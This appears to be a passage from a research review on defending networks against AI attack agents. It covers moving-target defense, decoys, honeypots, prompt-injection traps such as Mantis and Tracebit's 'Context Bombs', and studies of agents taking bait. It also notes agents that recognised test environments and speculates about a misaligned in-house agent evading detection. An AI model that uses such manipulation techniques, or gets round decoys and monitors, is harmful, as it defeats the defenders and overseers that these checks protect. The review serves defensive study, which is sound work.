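There is little evidence from live networks. Carroll and colleagues checked their models against recorded traffic from real networks. According to Sharma and colleagues, Al-Shaer and colleagues installed an earlier address-shuffling system on a university campus network and tested it against scanners inside and outside the network, but not against more capable attackers. *Chhoyhopper* is a working system that anyone can use, but its 3,000-year figure comes from a calculation. This work suggests that addresses can change on a real network without making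 it unusable, but it does not establish how long the changes delay a skilled intruder.

Ciocarlie and colleagues give four reasons why organisations rarely use moving-target defense. The changes often have to happen within seconds, which is too fast for human staff. The necessary expertise is scarce, a design for one network seldom suits another, and balancing security against speed and compatibility is hard. They suggest that AI agents could take over much of this work, but do not test the idea.

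### Attackers at machine speed

Attackers may benefit from AI just as much. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a system of AI agents carried out the whole intrusion, performing thousands of actions at machine speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is helping to make attacks faster and larger, though its effect on their frequency is unknown.

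Moving-target defense remains just as effective if attacker and defender speed up by the same factor. In Farhad and colleagues' formula, an attacker who needs 0.8 seconds against routes that change every second has the same chance of success as one who needs eight seconds against routes that change every ten. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds the same pattern for repairs rather than movement, in a model of vulnerabilities that arise and get fixed. When AI makes both attack and defense four times as fast, the usual number of open vulnerabilities stays the same, but it rises substantially when only the attack speeds up.

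If the attacker gets faster and the defender does not, attacks succeed much more often. Farhad and colleagues calculate that when routes change every 10 seconds, cutting the attacker's time from eight seconds to five raises its success rate from 4–20% to 25–50%. By the same formula, a two-stage attack that needs one second per stage would succeed 81% of the time. The defender would have to change routes every 1.25 seconds to bring that back to 4%. Every change uses some of the controller's capacity, and ordinary connections such as long file transfers would have to survive 48 changes a minute.

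AI agents are not always this fast. A language model may take several seconds to choose its next action, so an agent that stops to think between finding a target and using it could be slower than a simple attack program. Experiments are needed to show which effect matters more, but there appears to be no published test of a continually moving network against capable AI agents. Zheng and Zhu (2026) observe in *ZERO-APT* that researchers typically evaluate AI attack agents on static targets that neither detect attacks nor respond. Their system adds an AI defender that watches for attacks in real time. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes two lines of defensive work, neither of which involves movement: misleading an attacking agent through the text it reads, and auditing agents for compliance with the law.

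The closest test is a simulation by Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*. They made six versions of a company network with 11 machines, changing only the addresses. They trained several kinds of attack agent on five versions and tested them on the sixth. Agents that had learned to act on particular addresses did much worse on the new version. Agents built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, had the highest success rate there, although they sometimes repeated themselves or got stuck in loops of invalid actions.

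This suggests that new addresses are a much smaller obstacle for a language model than for an agent trained to follow a fixed routine. However, the addresses stayed the same during each attack. If they had changed halfway through, the agent's notes would have gone out of date, and it might have scanned again or fallen into the same loops more often. Current models are also considerably stronger than gpt-oss-120b.

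### Does movement raise an alarm?

A network that moves on a schedule does so whether or not an intruder is present, so the movement detects nothing. For this reason, Farhad and colleagues mark detection time as not applicable to their system. At best, the movement forces an attacker to scan repeatedly, which gives other monitoring tools more to detect.

Decoys do much better on this measure. Suppose 25 of the 256 addresses in the earlier example belong to decoys that look just like the server. An attacker that scans in random order would touch a decoy before finding the server 96% of the time, even if nothing moved. Moving the server after every probe would at most double the average search, and would raise no alarm. A few extra minutes help a defender only if something else has already detected the intruder and a person or program can respond in that time.

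A defender could combine the two methods by placing a decoy at each address a server has just left. Legitimate software should look up the new address, so contact with the old one would be suspicious. But some programs store addresses for a while and would set off false alarms just after each move. The defender would have to ignore contacts in those first few seconds, and might therefore miss a fast attacker.

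## Do AI agents take the bait?

In the main direct comparison so far, AI models chose to attack decoys about twice as often as people did. *Honeyquest for LLMs* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) tested 21 models from ten providers with the questionnaire that Kahlhofer and colleagues had given to 47 people. The models ranged from versions of Claude and GPT to small models adapted for security work. Each model marked lines to attack or to avoid in the same 174 text snapshots. The 10,962 answers amount to three per model for each snapshot.

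The researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells automated security testing and has also promoted tripwires in *From Honeypots to Active Directory Tripwires*. The table gives results from the company's summary of the study, *Hacking the Hackers*. Each percentage is the share of answers that marked the trap, or the real weakness, as something to attack.

| What the snapshot contained | Models | People |
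|---|---|---|
| A trap of any kind | 78.5% | 37% |
| A trap in a list of files | 82% | 42% |
| A trap in a web server's configuration file | 87% | 54% |
| A trap in a web server's reply | 84% | 36% |
| A trap in a record of web requests | 70% | 30% |
| A real weakness | 77.6% | 44% |

People attacked real weaknesses somewhat more often than traps, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The models attacked both at almost the same rate. The comparison is rough because the traps and the real weaknesses mostly appeared in different snapshots, but it suggests that the models hardly distinguished between them.

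A participant who marks more lines will hit more traps and find more real weaknesses. People marked something as exploitable in 44% of the harmless snapshots. *Hacking the Hackers* gives no such figure for the models. If the models marked something in nearly all of them, they were attacking indiscriminately, and it would be wrong to call them gullible. An alarm goes off in either case, but the difference matters for predicting what happens when an agent has a reason to be selective.

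The human results also need careful interpretation. *Hacking the Hackers* calls the 47 people "red-teamers", but most of the security professionals among them built security products. Half of their answers took 19 seconds or less, and on average they answered only 76 of the 174 snapshots. The summary also claims that every model took more bait than "the best human attackers", while the company's web page for the paper claims only that every model exceeded the human baseline, which is an average. Even the most cautious model, at 61%, was well above that average, but some individual people may have been too.

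### Obvious bait

Kahlhofer and colleagues found that people often saw through conspicuous bait such as a file called "passwords.txt". The models took obvious passwords and keys 83 to 100% of the time. *Hacking the Hackers* compares this with people who "recognize" the same bait 46 to 66% of the time. That appears to be a mistake, because in the original results people *took* the password file 46% of the time and a file called "private-key.pem" 66% of the time.

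The company advises defenders to make bait obvious and plant it everywhere. That may suit a network whose only intruders are AI models, but most defenders also face human intruders. The private key looks like better bait for both, because it was the file that tempted people most.

Snehal Antani, chief executive of Horizon3.ai, says the models behave this way because they learn about hacking from public material, such as vulnerability reports, and have seen little of how real companies arrange their networks (Chee, 2026, *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*). In his view, they therefore go for the things that public accounts of break-ins mention, such as files of login details. This explanation is plausible, but the questionnaire did not test it.

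### Naming the trap and attacking it anyway

The strongest models named traps in their written reasoning more often than the others, and then attacked them. Prinos and colleagues had expected stronger models to avoid obvious bait. Across the study, a model that had called something a trap still attacked it 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. The overall attack rate was 78.5%, so suspicion seems to have made little difference.

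Models that named traps more often were not noticeably better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 named a trap in 98% of its reasoning and took 73% of the bait, while Llama 4 Maverick named one in 10% and took 68%. The rank correlation between naming traps and taking the bait was 0.08, where zero means no relationship. But with only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

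The way the study counts recognition is a problem because the study asked every model to look for traps, so a thorough answer will usually mention them. A model that mentions a trap in 98% of its answers may be doing so routinely. The figures also can't show much about whether suspicion changes behavior. If Opus 4.8 took 73% of the bait overall and named a trap 98% of the time, its rate of taking bait after naming a trap must be between about 72% and 74%, which is close to its overall rate. A better test would compare how often models call a trap line suspicious with how often they call a harmless line suspicious.

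The examples in *Hacking the Hackers* are mixed. One model called a conspicuous password file "an obvious honeypot" and attacked it, which is exactly the behavior in question. Three longer quotations fit less well:

- Opus 4.8 attacked a planted web request after concluding that "nothing here is shaped like deliberate bait", so it had not recognised the trap.
- Kimi K2.5 dismissed two lines as honeypots and then attacked a third, which was a trap that it had taken for something valuable.
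- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a very old version of a web server, noting that it might be a honeypot but was "worth probing". Kahlhofer and colleagues list that line as a real weakness, so attacking it was correct.

Some of the 73.4% may therefore be models that spotted one trap and missed another. This also happens in longer attacks. For *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, researchers at Soongsil University told an attack program called ARTEX to distrust convenient shortcuts, then ran it against websites with planted fake secrets. ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those, it correctly identified another item as a decoy in the same report.

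Attacking a suspected trap can also be a reasonable decision. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if a target is real and loses *L* if it is a trap, and thinks the chance of a trap is *p*. Attacking pays on average as long as (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means as long as

*p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

In a questionnaire, *L*, the loss from being caught, is zero because nothing happens to a model that marks a trap for attack. Attacking therefore makes sense however strong the suspicion. If *L* is nine times the value of the target, the attacker should leave alone anything with more than a 10% chance of being a trap. A criminal who can start another agent for a few dollars loses little when one is caught. A misaligned agent that expects its operators to shut it down after one alarm has much more to lose, and the questionnaire provides little evidence about how it would behave.

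The result is still good for detection because a tripwire responds to what an agent does. An agent that suspects a trap but takes the bait sets off the same alarm as one that suspects nothing. If an intruder found three baits and decided about each one independently, it would take at least one 99% of the time at the models' rate and 75% of the time at the human rate. Real decisions are less independent. For example, an agent with a firm rule against using passwords it finds would probably leave all three baits alone.

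### Going after the fake and the real together

People had marked a real weakness 22% less often when a trap was nearby. Traps gave no such protection against the models, which marked the real weakness 9.9% more often when a trap was present, a difference small enough to be chance.

*Hacking the Hackers* attributes this to an AI agent's ability to pursue many things in parallel, so it pursues both the bait and the real target. Marking two lines carried no penalty for the model or for the people, yet the people still missed real weaknesses because their attention was limited. A model processes every line of a short text and doesn't need to stop at the first interesting one.

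A defender therefore can't leave a known weakness open and hope that a nearby decoy will draw an AI agent away from it. The decoy may reveal the agent without stopping it, so somebody has to cut off the agent's access before it reaches the real target. Antani tells organisations to keep patching their systems and restricting access to them, and adds that a capable attacker may recognise the decoys.

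Decoys might also divert an agent by using up its time, which the questionnaire can't rule out. An agent in a real network has a limited number of steps and can keep only so much text in view, and each visit to a decoy uses some of both. Only longer attacks can show whether this causes a useful delay.

### Do stronger models take less bait?

*Hacking the Hackers* concludes that "capability doesn't buy resistance", but its own figures for successive versions of the same models suggest that greater capability may provide some resistance.

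| Developer | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 92% | Opus 4.7: 77%; Opus 4.8: 73% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 82% | GPT-5.5: 72% |

Two families are not enough to establish a trend, and 72% is still a very high rate for an alarm. But both families moved in the same direction, and both companies have since released stronger models, so a defender relying on the 78.5% average may already be using an outdated figure.

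Models built to reason at length before answering were not consistently more or less likely to take the bait than other models. Kimi K2 Thinking took the least bait of all 21 models, at 61%, while Kimi K2.5 was among the four that took the most, at 92%. Among DeepSeek's models, the reasoning model R1 took 84% and the later V3.2 took 73%. These models differ in much more than how long they reason, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

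A low rate of taking the bait doesn't always indicate good judgement. Foundation-Sec, a small model adapted for security work, took 63% of the bait, less than any Claude or GPT model, but *Hacking the Hackers* notes that the security models rarely mentioned traps at all. They may have marked fewer lines overall. Each model's rate of finding real weaknesses would help to settle that, but the summary gives only the average.

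### One question at a time

According to *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026), each model in the study answered in one turn, from one fixed prompt, with no tools and no memory of earlier snapshots. The researchers chose this design to separate a model's judgment from the software that lets it plan and act, and they call for further tests with that software restored. The questions covered only the stage at which an attacker looks around, not moving between machines or stealing data.

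Each of these limits could change the result. A real agent can look at a file's surroundings before opening it, and may notice that three different servers contain the same suspicious password. It may also become less careful over hundreds of steps, or lose track of a warning it wrote down an hour earlier. The fixed prompt is a particular weakness, because Prinos and colleagues measured how 21 models respond to one set of instructions, and an attacker can write others. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind attacks, points out that attack agents can recognise and avoid honeypots. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites work by Cordeiro and colleagues showing that the right prompt can make agents good at spotting them.

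The results also seem to conflict with an experiment by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. Tracebit reports that telling agents deception might be present cut the share of full break-ins from 20% to 3%. According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues regard the conflict as unexplained. Part of the explanation may be that the two studies measured different things. An agent warned about decoys could keep touching them but become too hesitant to finish the attack. The questionnaire also asked every model to look for traps, so it had no unwarned group for comparison.

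### ARTEX in a cloud full of traps

Tracebit has also tested whole attacks. Its *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, from November 2026, describes 59 runs of the ARTEX program in a copy of a company's Amazon cloud account. ARTEX coordinates a team of AI agents that work towards a goal the attacker sets. Its developer released it in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it in real intrusions by late August, according to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. The developer withdrew the original in October, but modified copies still circulate, and Tracebit used one.

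Tracebit says its test accounts contain around 300 resources and are deliberately vulnerable, with several routes to sensitive data. The agents began with limited permissions. For these runs, the company added nine decoys it calls Context Bombs, which are meant to disrupt an AI attacker as well as reveal it. One was a fake security report that listed truly vulnerable resources as honeypots.

Every one of the 59 runs touched a decoy. An "objective" in the table is a confirmed success, such as reaching protected data.

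| Model running in ARTEX | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective, in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
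| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | none |

This is much stronger evidence for detection than the questionnaire, because the agents had tools, chose their own next steps and actually touched the decoys. With no misses in 59 runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The alarms also came early. The gap between the median first touch of a decoy and the median first objective ranges from about 11 minutes for GPT-5.6 Cyber to about 46 minutes for GLM-5.3. These gaps are only a rough guide to how long a defender would have to respond, because several of the objective times come from one or two runs and the decoys probably delayed the agents. Tracebit says that without decoys, an AI agent typically takes 15 to 20 minutes to compromise one of the company's test accounts completely, so an alarm in the second minute would leave perhaps 15 minutes to respond.

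ARTEX reached an objective in 58 of 60 comparison runs without decoys, and in 11 runs with them. That is a large effect, but every run with decoys included all nine traps, which Tracebit had designed to mislead language models. No group of runs had only ordinary decoys, so the experiment can't show how much of the protection an ordinary fake password would have provided.

GPT-6 Astra took three times as long as any other model to touch its first decoy. It may have been more careful, or just slower. The number of real resources it visited before that first touch would help distinguish the two, but Tracebit reports only the time. The delay matters if it came from greater care, because 12 minutes is most of the time an agent needs to take over an undefended account.

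Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results because it sells decoys meant to fool intruders. It has called AI attackers an "existential threat" to a company like itself, and it uses its test results to promote deception as a defense, as in *Making attacking agents pay* (2026). It has also disclosed faults in its earlier tests. Some agents noticed that the cloud account was fake, and an agent that knows it is in a test has little reason to avoid a decoy. Other agents completed attacks that the scoring program failed to count.

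The result may depend more on ARTEX itself than on any of this. Google's incident responders, whom Tracebit cites, say that programs of this kind give up stealth for speed. In one real intrusion, an agent using ARTEX listed more than 110,000 entries from a company's directory of users and machines. In another, an agent emailed more than 1,300 of the victim's staff. A screenshot published by Tracebit shows that ARTEX had tested 248 of 349 assets. If nine of those 349 were decoys and ARTEX had chosen its 248 at random, the chance of missing all nine would have been about 1 in 90,000. An intruder that tries most of what it can find will touch a decoy whether or not it is easily fooled. But an organisation's own agent usually knows where its files are, and could do a lot of harm without opening anything unfamiliar.

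## Can decoys slow an AI agent or stop it reaching its goal?

An agent that touches a decoy reveals itself, but it may still complete its attack. An agent may also reach its goal without touching a decoy, as Ghifiardi found in the first study of *Optional Traps*. The target was a small web service holding protected records. One of its debugging pages leaked a real key, and Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere, including a backup file with a fake key. The attacker was an AI agent running on a 9.7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

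In both sessions with decoys, the agent read the leaked key and exported the records in six requests, which took about a minute. It never requested a decoy. In a third session, with no decoys, the same agent also found the key but kept sending it to the wrong address until its three minutes ran out. The agent's better results with decoys are almost certainly due to chance, since there was only one session per condition, but the sessions do show that an agent with a working route can ignore a decoy placed beside it.

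### Closing the leak and baiting it

In the second study, Ghifiardi put the bait where the leak had been. A 4-billion-parameter model attacked the service 60 times, 20 under each of three conditions.

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
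| Hardened, with a decoy | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The middle condition shows that closing the leak was enough to stop the thefts. Without that condition, the study would have found only that thefts fell from 20 to 0 when the defender added a decoy. That drop would have been highly statistically significant, and readers would naturally have credited the decoy.

The decoy did help detect the agent. In 19 of the 20 sessions, the agent used the fake key, which identified it and caused the service to refuse its later requests. In the other session, it read the page with the fake key but tried a different, invalid credential and ran out of turns.

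These results don't show that decoys can never prevent a theft. Hardening had already brought thefts to zero, so the decoy couldn't reduce them further. The agent could make only eight requests, and its instructions named the pages to look at, so it had little chance of finding another way in. The test also had only one target, with one weakness. Even for this model, 20 sessions without a theft are compatible with a true theft rate of up to 16%. Real networks have weaknesses that their owners don't know about, and these are the main argument for using decoys to delay or divert an agent.

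### Traps written for language models

Early attempts to do more than detect AI attackers exploited the agents' tendency to act on whatever text they read. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, which sets up decoy services and plants instructions in their replies to mislead the attacking agent. Planting instructions in text that an AI model will read is called prompt injection, and attackers more often use it against other people's agents.

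Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, relied mainly on false information instead. Their traps make real assets look uninteresting, offer false leads or keep the agent busy with pointless work. They ran PentestGPT, an attack program using the model GPT-4o, against 11 practice machines, three times each without traps and three times each with ten traps planted on the machine. With the traps in place, PentestGPT never identified a way in.

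The researchers describe this as a 100% success rate, but the agent often failed even without the traps. It broke into the machines in only 14 of 33 undefended attempts and never got into four of the 11 machines, so the traps could prevent break-ins on only seven. The agent also took full control of one machine in all three undefended attempts despite never breaking into it, presumably because the researchers tested the stages of the attack separately. They did not test a repaired machine.

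Part of the effect came from PentestGPT's limited ability to manage its own notes, which include a written list of possible tasks. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave it one obviously valuable task, logging in with verified credentials, and then added irrelevant ones. Once the list had about 60 tasks, the program chose the valuable one about 20% of the time, down from 100% at the start.

Newer agents seem to cope much better with fixed traps. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 traps based on Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* on four models released in 2026. Each model attacked 15 web applications, with and without the traps. In both cases, the models exploited the application in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application. They ignored six traps because they didn't match what the models were looking for, and dropped five more after one or two checks.

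This measure could miss a moderate effect, because a combination counted as exploited if any of three attempts succeeded. If the traps had cut an agent's chance of success from 90% to 60% per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts would have fallen only from 99.9% to 93.6%. The traps may therefore have slowed the attackers or made some attempts fail, but they did not provide the complete protection reported in 2025.

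Planted instructions look like the least durable kind of trap. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that adding them made most of their other traps less effective, often because the model noticed the manipulation. According to *Say Shibboleth*, developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist such instructions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the strongest automated attacks still succeed against even the most robust models. But those attacks can keep revising their text until something works, while a defender has to plant the text in advance, usually without knowing which model will read it.

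A related trap uses the attacking model's safety training to stop it. Tracebit's *Context bombs* (July 2026) describes a short piece of text, placed in a decoy secret, that makes the model refuse to continue. Across five models and 152 runs, the text cut complete takeovers of a cloud account from 36% to 1%. Tracebit had left ten attack routes open in the account, so the agents stopped even though they could still have succeeded. But the trap works only on models that refuse such requests, and Tracebit notes that some newer models have had their refusals removed.

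### Decoys that answer back

AgentSnare uses a decoy that grows as the agent explores it. The web application advertises what looks like a login for maintenance staff, which leads to a fake server. When the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model generates one that fits what the agent has been looking for. Ordinary software records each generated file, so its contents are the same if the agent opens it again.

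Wang and colleagues compared AgentSnare with the fixed traps and with two existing honeypots that used the same fake login. The agent could make up to 200 tool calls (single actions) in each attack.

| Defense | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Claims of success based on fake evidence | Combinations exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Fixed traps | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie, a honeypot with scripted replies | 16% | 29% | 19 of 60 |
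| HoneyLLMd, a honeypot that uses a language model | 28% | 71% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 50% | 90% | 0 of 60 |

This is good evidence that a decoy can divert an agent from a target that is still open to attack. The comparison with Cowrie is especially useful because both decoys had the same entrance, but the agents did much worse against the one that kept producing believable new material.

The result might not hold for an attacker with more time. Agents used half of their calls on AgentSnare, which left up to 100 for everything else. If that share stayed the same, an agent with 400 calls could use as many on the real application as an agent with 200 calls could without AgentSnare. The researchers did not test longer attacks.

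Lost calls may not be the main reason the attacks failed, though. In a separate test with one attacking model, three simplified versions of the system absorbed nearly as many calls as the full version, within six percentage points. The attacker still exploited one, three and four of the 15 applications against those versions. It exploited none against the full version and six with no defense. These numbers are small, so chance may explain some of the difference. The attacks may also have failed because the agents believed they had already succeeded. They made 724 valid claims to have completed the task, and based 648 of them on fake evidence. A criminal who tries to use the stolen data and finds it worthless could send the agent back.

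The results for AgentTrap, a similar system, are much weaker. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight publicly available attack programs, each with two models and three runs per model, against a web application with a real weakness. AgentTrap's decoy was a separate page that adapted its replies to the attacker. Without a defense, 46 of the 48 attacks succeeded. A decoy with a fixed reply reduced that to 44, and AgentTrap reduced it to 38.

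Most of the reduction came from two of the eight programs, whose combined successes fell from 11 of 12 to 5 of 12. The other six went from 35 of 36 to 33 of 36. Five of the six successes lost in the first two programs involved the weaker of the two models. AgentTrap is also designed to obtain the attacker's own credentials, which worked in nine runs, all with the same two programs. The fixed-reply decoy increased the time and the amount of text that agents used, but AgentTrap did not consistently increase either.

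AgentSnare and AgentTrap both leave the real weakness within the agent's reach, so they depend on the agent preferring the decoy. Their results may differ because of the quality of the decoys, but the researchers also used different attack programs, models and targets, so the results can't be compared directly.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

The system in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* takes the choice away from the agent, because a router sends a confirmed attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Before the application goes online, two AI agents read its source code, list up to ten places where an attack seems likely, and plan decoys for those places. The router treats a visitor as an attacker if they touch a decoy or attack one of the listed places.

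The researchers compared this system with no defense. They used ARTEX, the attack program from Tracebit's November test, here running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defense | Real target compromised, with the system | Attack succeeded only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
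| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of the 40 tasks in the second row had no valid run with the system in place, mostly because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool. None of the discarded runs compromised the real target either.

The last column shows that ARTEX often still broke in, but to the copy rather than the real application. This kind of diversion should depend less on fooling a strong model, because it doesn't require the agent to waste time or believe a false lead. But the router must identify the attacker before a working attack reaches the real application. It took a median of 27 seconds to identify the attacker on the first set of tasks and 20 seconds on the new ones.

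In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the router identified the attacker from its attack on a predicted weak point, which is ordinary attack detection and involves no decoy. A defender who detects an attack can also block the attacker, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare their system with blocking. Their results therefore can't show whether sending the attacker to a copy protects the application better than refusing its requests.

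Decoys were more useful when the prediction missed the real weak point. The planning agents made this mistake in six of the 15 applications in the first set that ARTEX had compromised without the defense and that had a valid run with it. The router still caught ARTEX all six times, either through a decoy or through an attack on another predicted weak point. In one case this took more than 31,000 requests, all to a page that didn't exist. The router caught ARTEX because ARTEX tried so many things. An agent that went straight to an unpredicted weakness could have finished before the router identified it.

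Adding a language model that created new decoys during the attack made no clear difference. Opus 4.8 compromised five applications defended by the basic system and one defended by the fuller system, which added both this model and stricter rules for identifying attackers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### Slower attacks and larger bills

SANS, which trains security staff, recommends using decoys liberally, partly because they slow an autonomous attacker. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* (October 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of delay. The company ran 773 attacks, each limited to two hours, with seven models in a deliberately vulnerable cloud account.

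The control condition included ordinary decoys that raise an alarm, but agents still reached at least one objective, such as protected data or higher privileges, in 70 of 71 control runs. Ordinary decoys therefore almost never stopped the agents, which fits Ghifiardi's result. Tracebit's *ai agents vs canaries* describes an earlier test of 951 attacks in which agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights. Decoys warned the defender before the first critical action in 95.9% of runs, with a median lead of eight minutes.

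For the October test, Tracebit added nine Context Bombs. With all nine in place, only 13 of 70 runs reached an objective, and the average number of objectives per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. The models differed widely:

- GPT-5.6 Cyber and the versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek that Tracebit tested reached an objective in none of their 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 in the control condition.
- GLM succeeded in two of ten runs and Claude Opus in three of ten.
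- GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eight of ten.

The most effective trap was the fake security report that described vulnerable resources as decoys. By itself, it cut successful runs for the first four models from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents treated the report as accurate and gave up, although the targets were real. Astra, however, reached its objectives sooner with the report than in the control condition.

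Tracebit reports that Astra ran for 81 minutes on average with all the traps, compared with 9 minutes without them. A defender would not necessarily have gained 72 minutes, because the figure includes time Astra spent working after reaching an objective. Average times to the first objective can also mislead, because they leave out failed runs.

Two other results measure delay more reliably. Counting every run, agents had reached an objective within five minutes in 41 of 71 control runs and in none of the 70 runs with all nine traps. A single trap that gave the agent encrypted material to crack raised GLM's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, which gave defenders 27 more minutes to respond. It didn't stop GLM, which succeeded in all ten runs both with and without the trap, so failed runs can't have distorted the averages.

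The traps also made attacks more expensive. Tracebit calculates that spending on the attacking models rose from $1.33 to $31.10 per objective, or 23 times, mostly because agents completed fewer objectives. The cost of running an agent rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times, depending on the model. Astra's average cost rose from $5.55 for 2.4 objectives to $21.77 for 1.1, or from about $2.30 to $20 per objective, which is unlikely to discourage anyone who wants a company's data.

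### Repairs, stronger models and second attempts

Of these experiments, only Ghifiardi's included a hardened control. If the defender had known about the weaknesses and repaired them, the traps would have had much less to prevent. This most weakens Tracebit's results on prevention, because Tracebit created the weaknesses itself by misconfiguring the account, and a careful security review might have found many of them. The results on delay have the same limitation, since an agent with no route to its goal doesn't need delaying.

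For decoy systems meant to protect against unknown weaknesses, a target repaired with the same effort would be a fairer comparison than a fully repaired one. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, the planning agents' lists of suspicious places included the vulnerable code in 22 of 39 applications in the first set. A defender could have used those lists to fix or restrict the listed code. If that had stopped about half the attacks, the decoys would have added less protection than the headline figures suggest, but still a substantial amount.

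Traps that depend on misleading the agent seem likely to work less well against stronger models. AgentTrap worked mainly on a weaker model, fixed traps that defeated GPT-4o had no measurable effect on its successors, and Astra usually succeeded despite all nine of Tracebit's traps. Tracebit also reports finding more capable models harder to deceive. AgentSnare is the main counterexample. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 13 of 15 applications when they had no defense and none when AgentSnare protected them, although it spent only 47% of its calls on the decoy.

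The software around the model can matter as much as the model. In Tracebit's November test, the attack program ARTEX did better running on GLM-5.3 than on Astra, whereas Astra had done better than GLM-5.3 in October. A single test of a model is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle traps in another attack program.

A larger budget also helps the attacker. Claude Opus succeeded in three of ten runs against Tracebit's full set of traps. If that rate held and attempts were independent, an attacker who started five agents would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have the time and money to run attempts in parallel. But the failed attempts would probably set off alarms, so this strategy works best when nobody responds. An organisation's own misaligned agent may get only one attempt if its operators shut it down after the first alarm.

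Decoys can therefore prevent harm indirectly, by triggering a response in time. Ghifiardi tested this on a cloud server by giving a scripted attacker a valid key, so that only detection could stop it. When the attacker logged in to a honeypot, the system withdrew its access, and its next attempt to export the records failed within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate user on the same system completed all 100 requests. This single measurement under simple conditions suggests that a defender with an automatic response needs to delay an attacker only very briefly. If a person has to read the alert and decide what to do, the defender needs minutes, and Tracebit's traps could provide some of that time.

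Automatic responses can be incomplete or cut off the wrong agent. In one of Ghifiardi's tests with groups of agents, the system cut off three attackers 39 to 59 seconds after giving them the fake key, but the other agents in the group kept their access. In another, it cut off a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one.

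## Have honeypots caught AI agents outside the laboratory?

AI agents take most of the bait in laboratory tests, but the researchers in those tests know that the attacker is an agent because they started it. Someone who runs a honeypot on the open internet sees only logins and commands, which could come from a person, a script or an agent. Telling them apart is hard even for large security firms. After researchers disclosed critical flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, the web security firm Cloudflare saw hacking attempts rise into the millions, and Chee reports that it is unclear whether those attempts used AI.

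### Two signals

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, has run the best-known search for AI agents among ordinary attackers, reported in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025). The researchers adapted a standard remote-login honeypot and planted short written instructions in its replies and files. A simple script ignores these instructions. A language model may follow them, but so may a curious person, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents, which ran on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. The automated attackers that reached the honeypot were even faster, at 0.67 seconds on average, so speed alone would not identify an agent.

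An attacker that responds to the planted text counts as a potential AI agent, and one that also responds quickly counts as confirmed. The researchers placed the honeypot at ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it sensitive-sounding domain names, and listed it on search engines that hackers use.

The table shows how the counts grew. The middle row comes from Dropzone AI, a security company, and the last row comes from the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*.

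| Date | Attempts recorded | Potential AI agents | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | – |
| Later in 2025 | over 12.4 million | 9 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |

The 14 potential agents are 14 attempts from seven internet addresses. The three confirmed attempts came from three different addresses. Ten of the other eleven came from three addresses, two of which are so similar that they probably belong to the same network. The honeypot may therefore have recorded only six or seven suspected attackers in more than a year.

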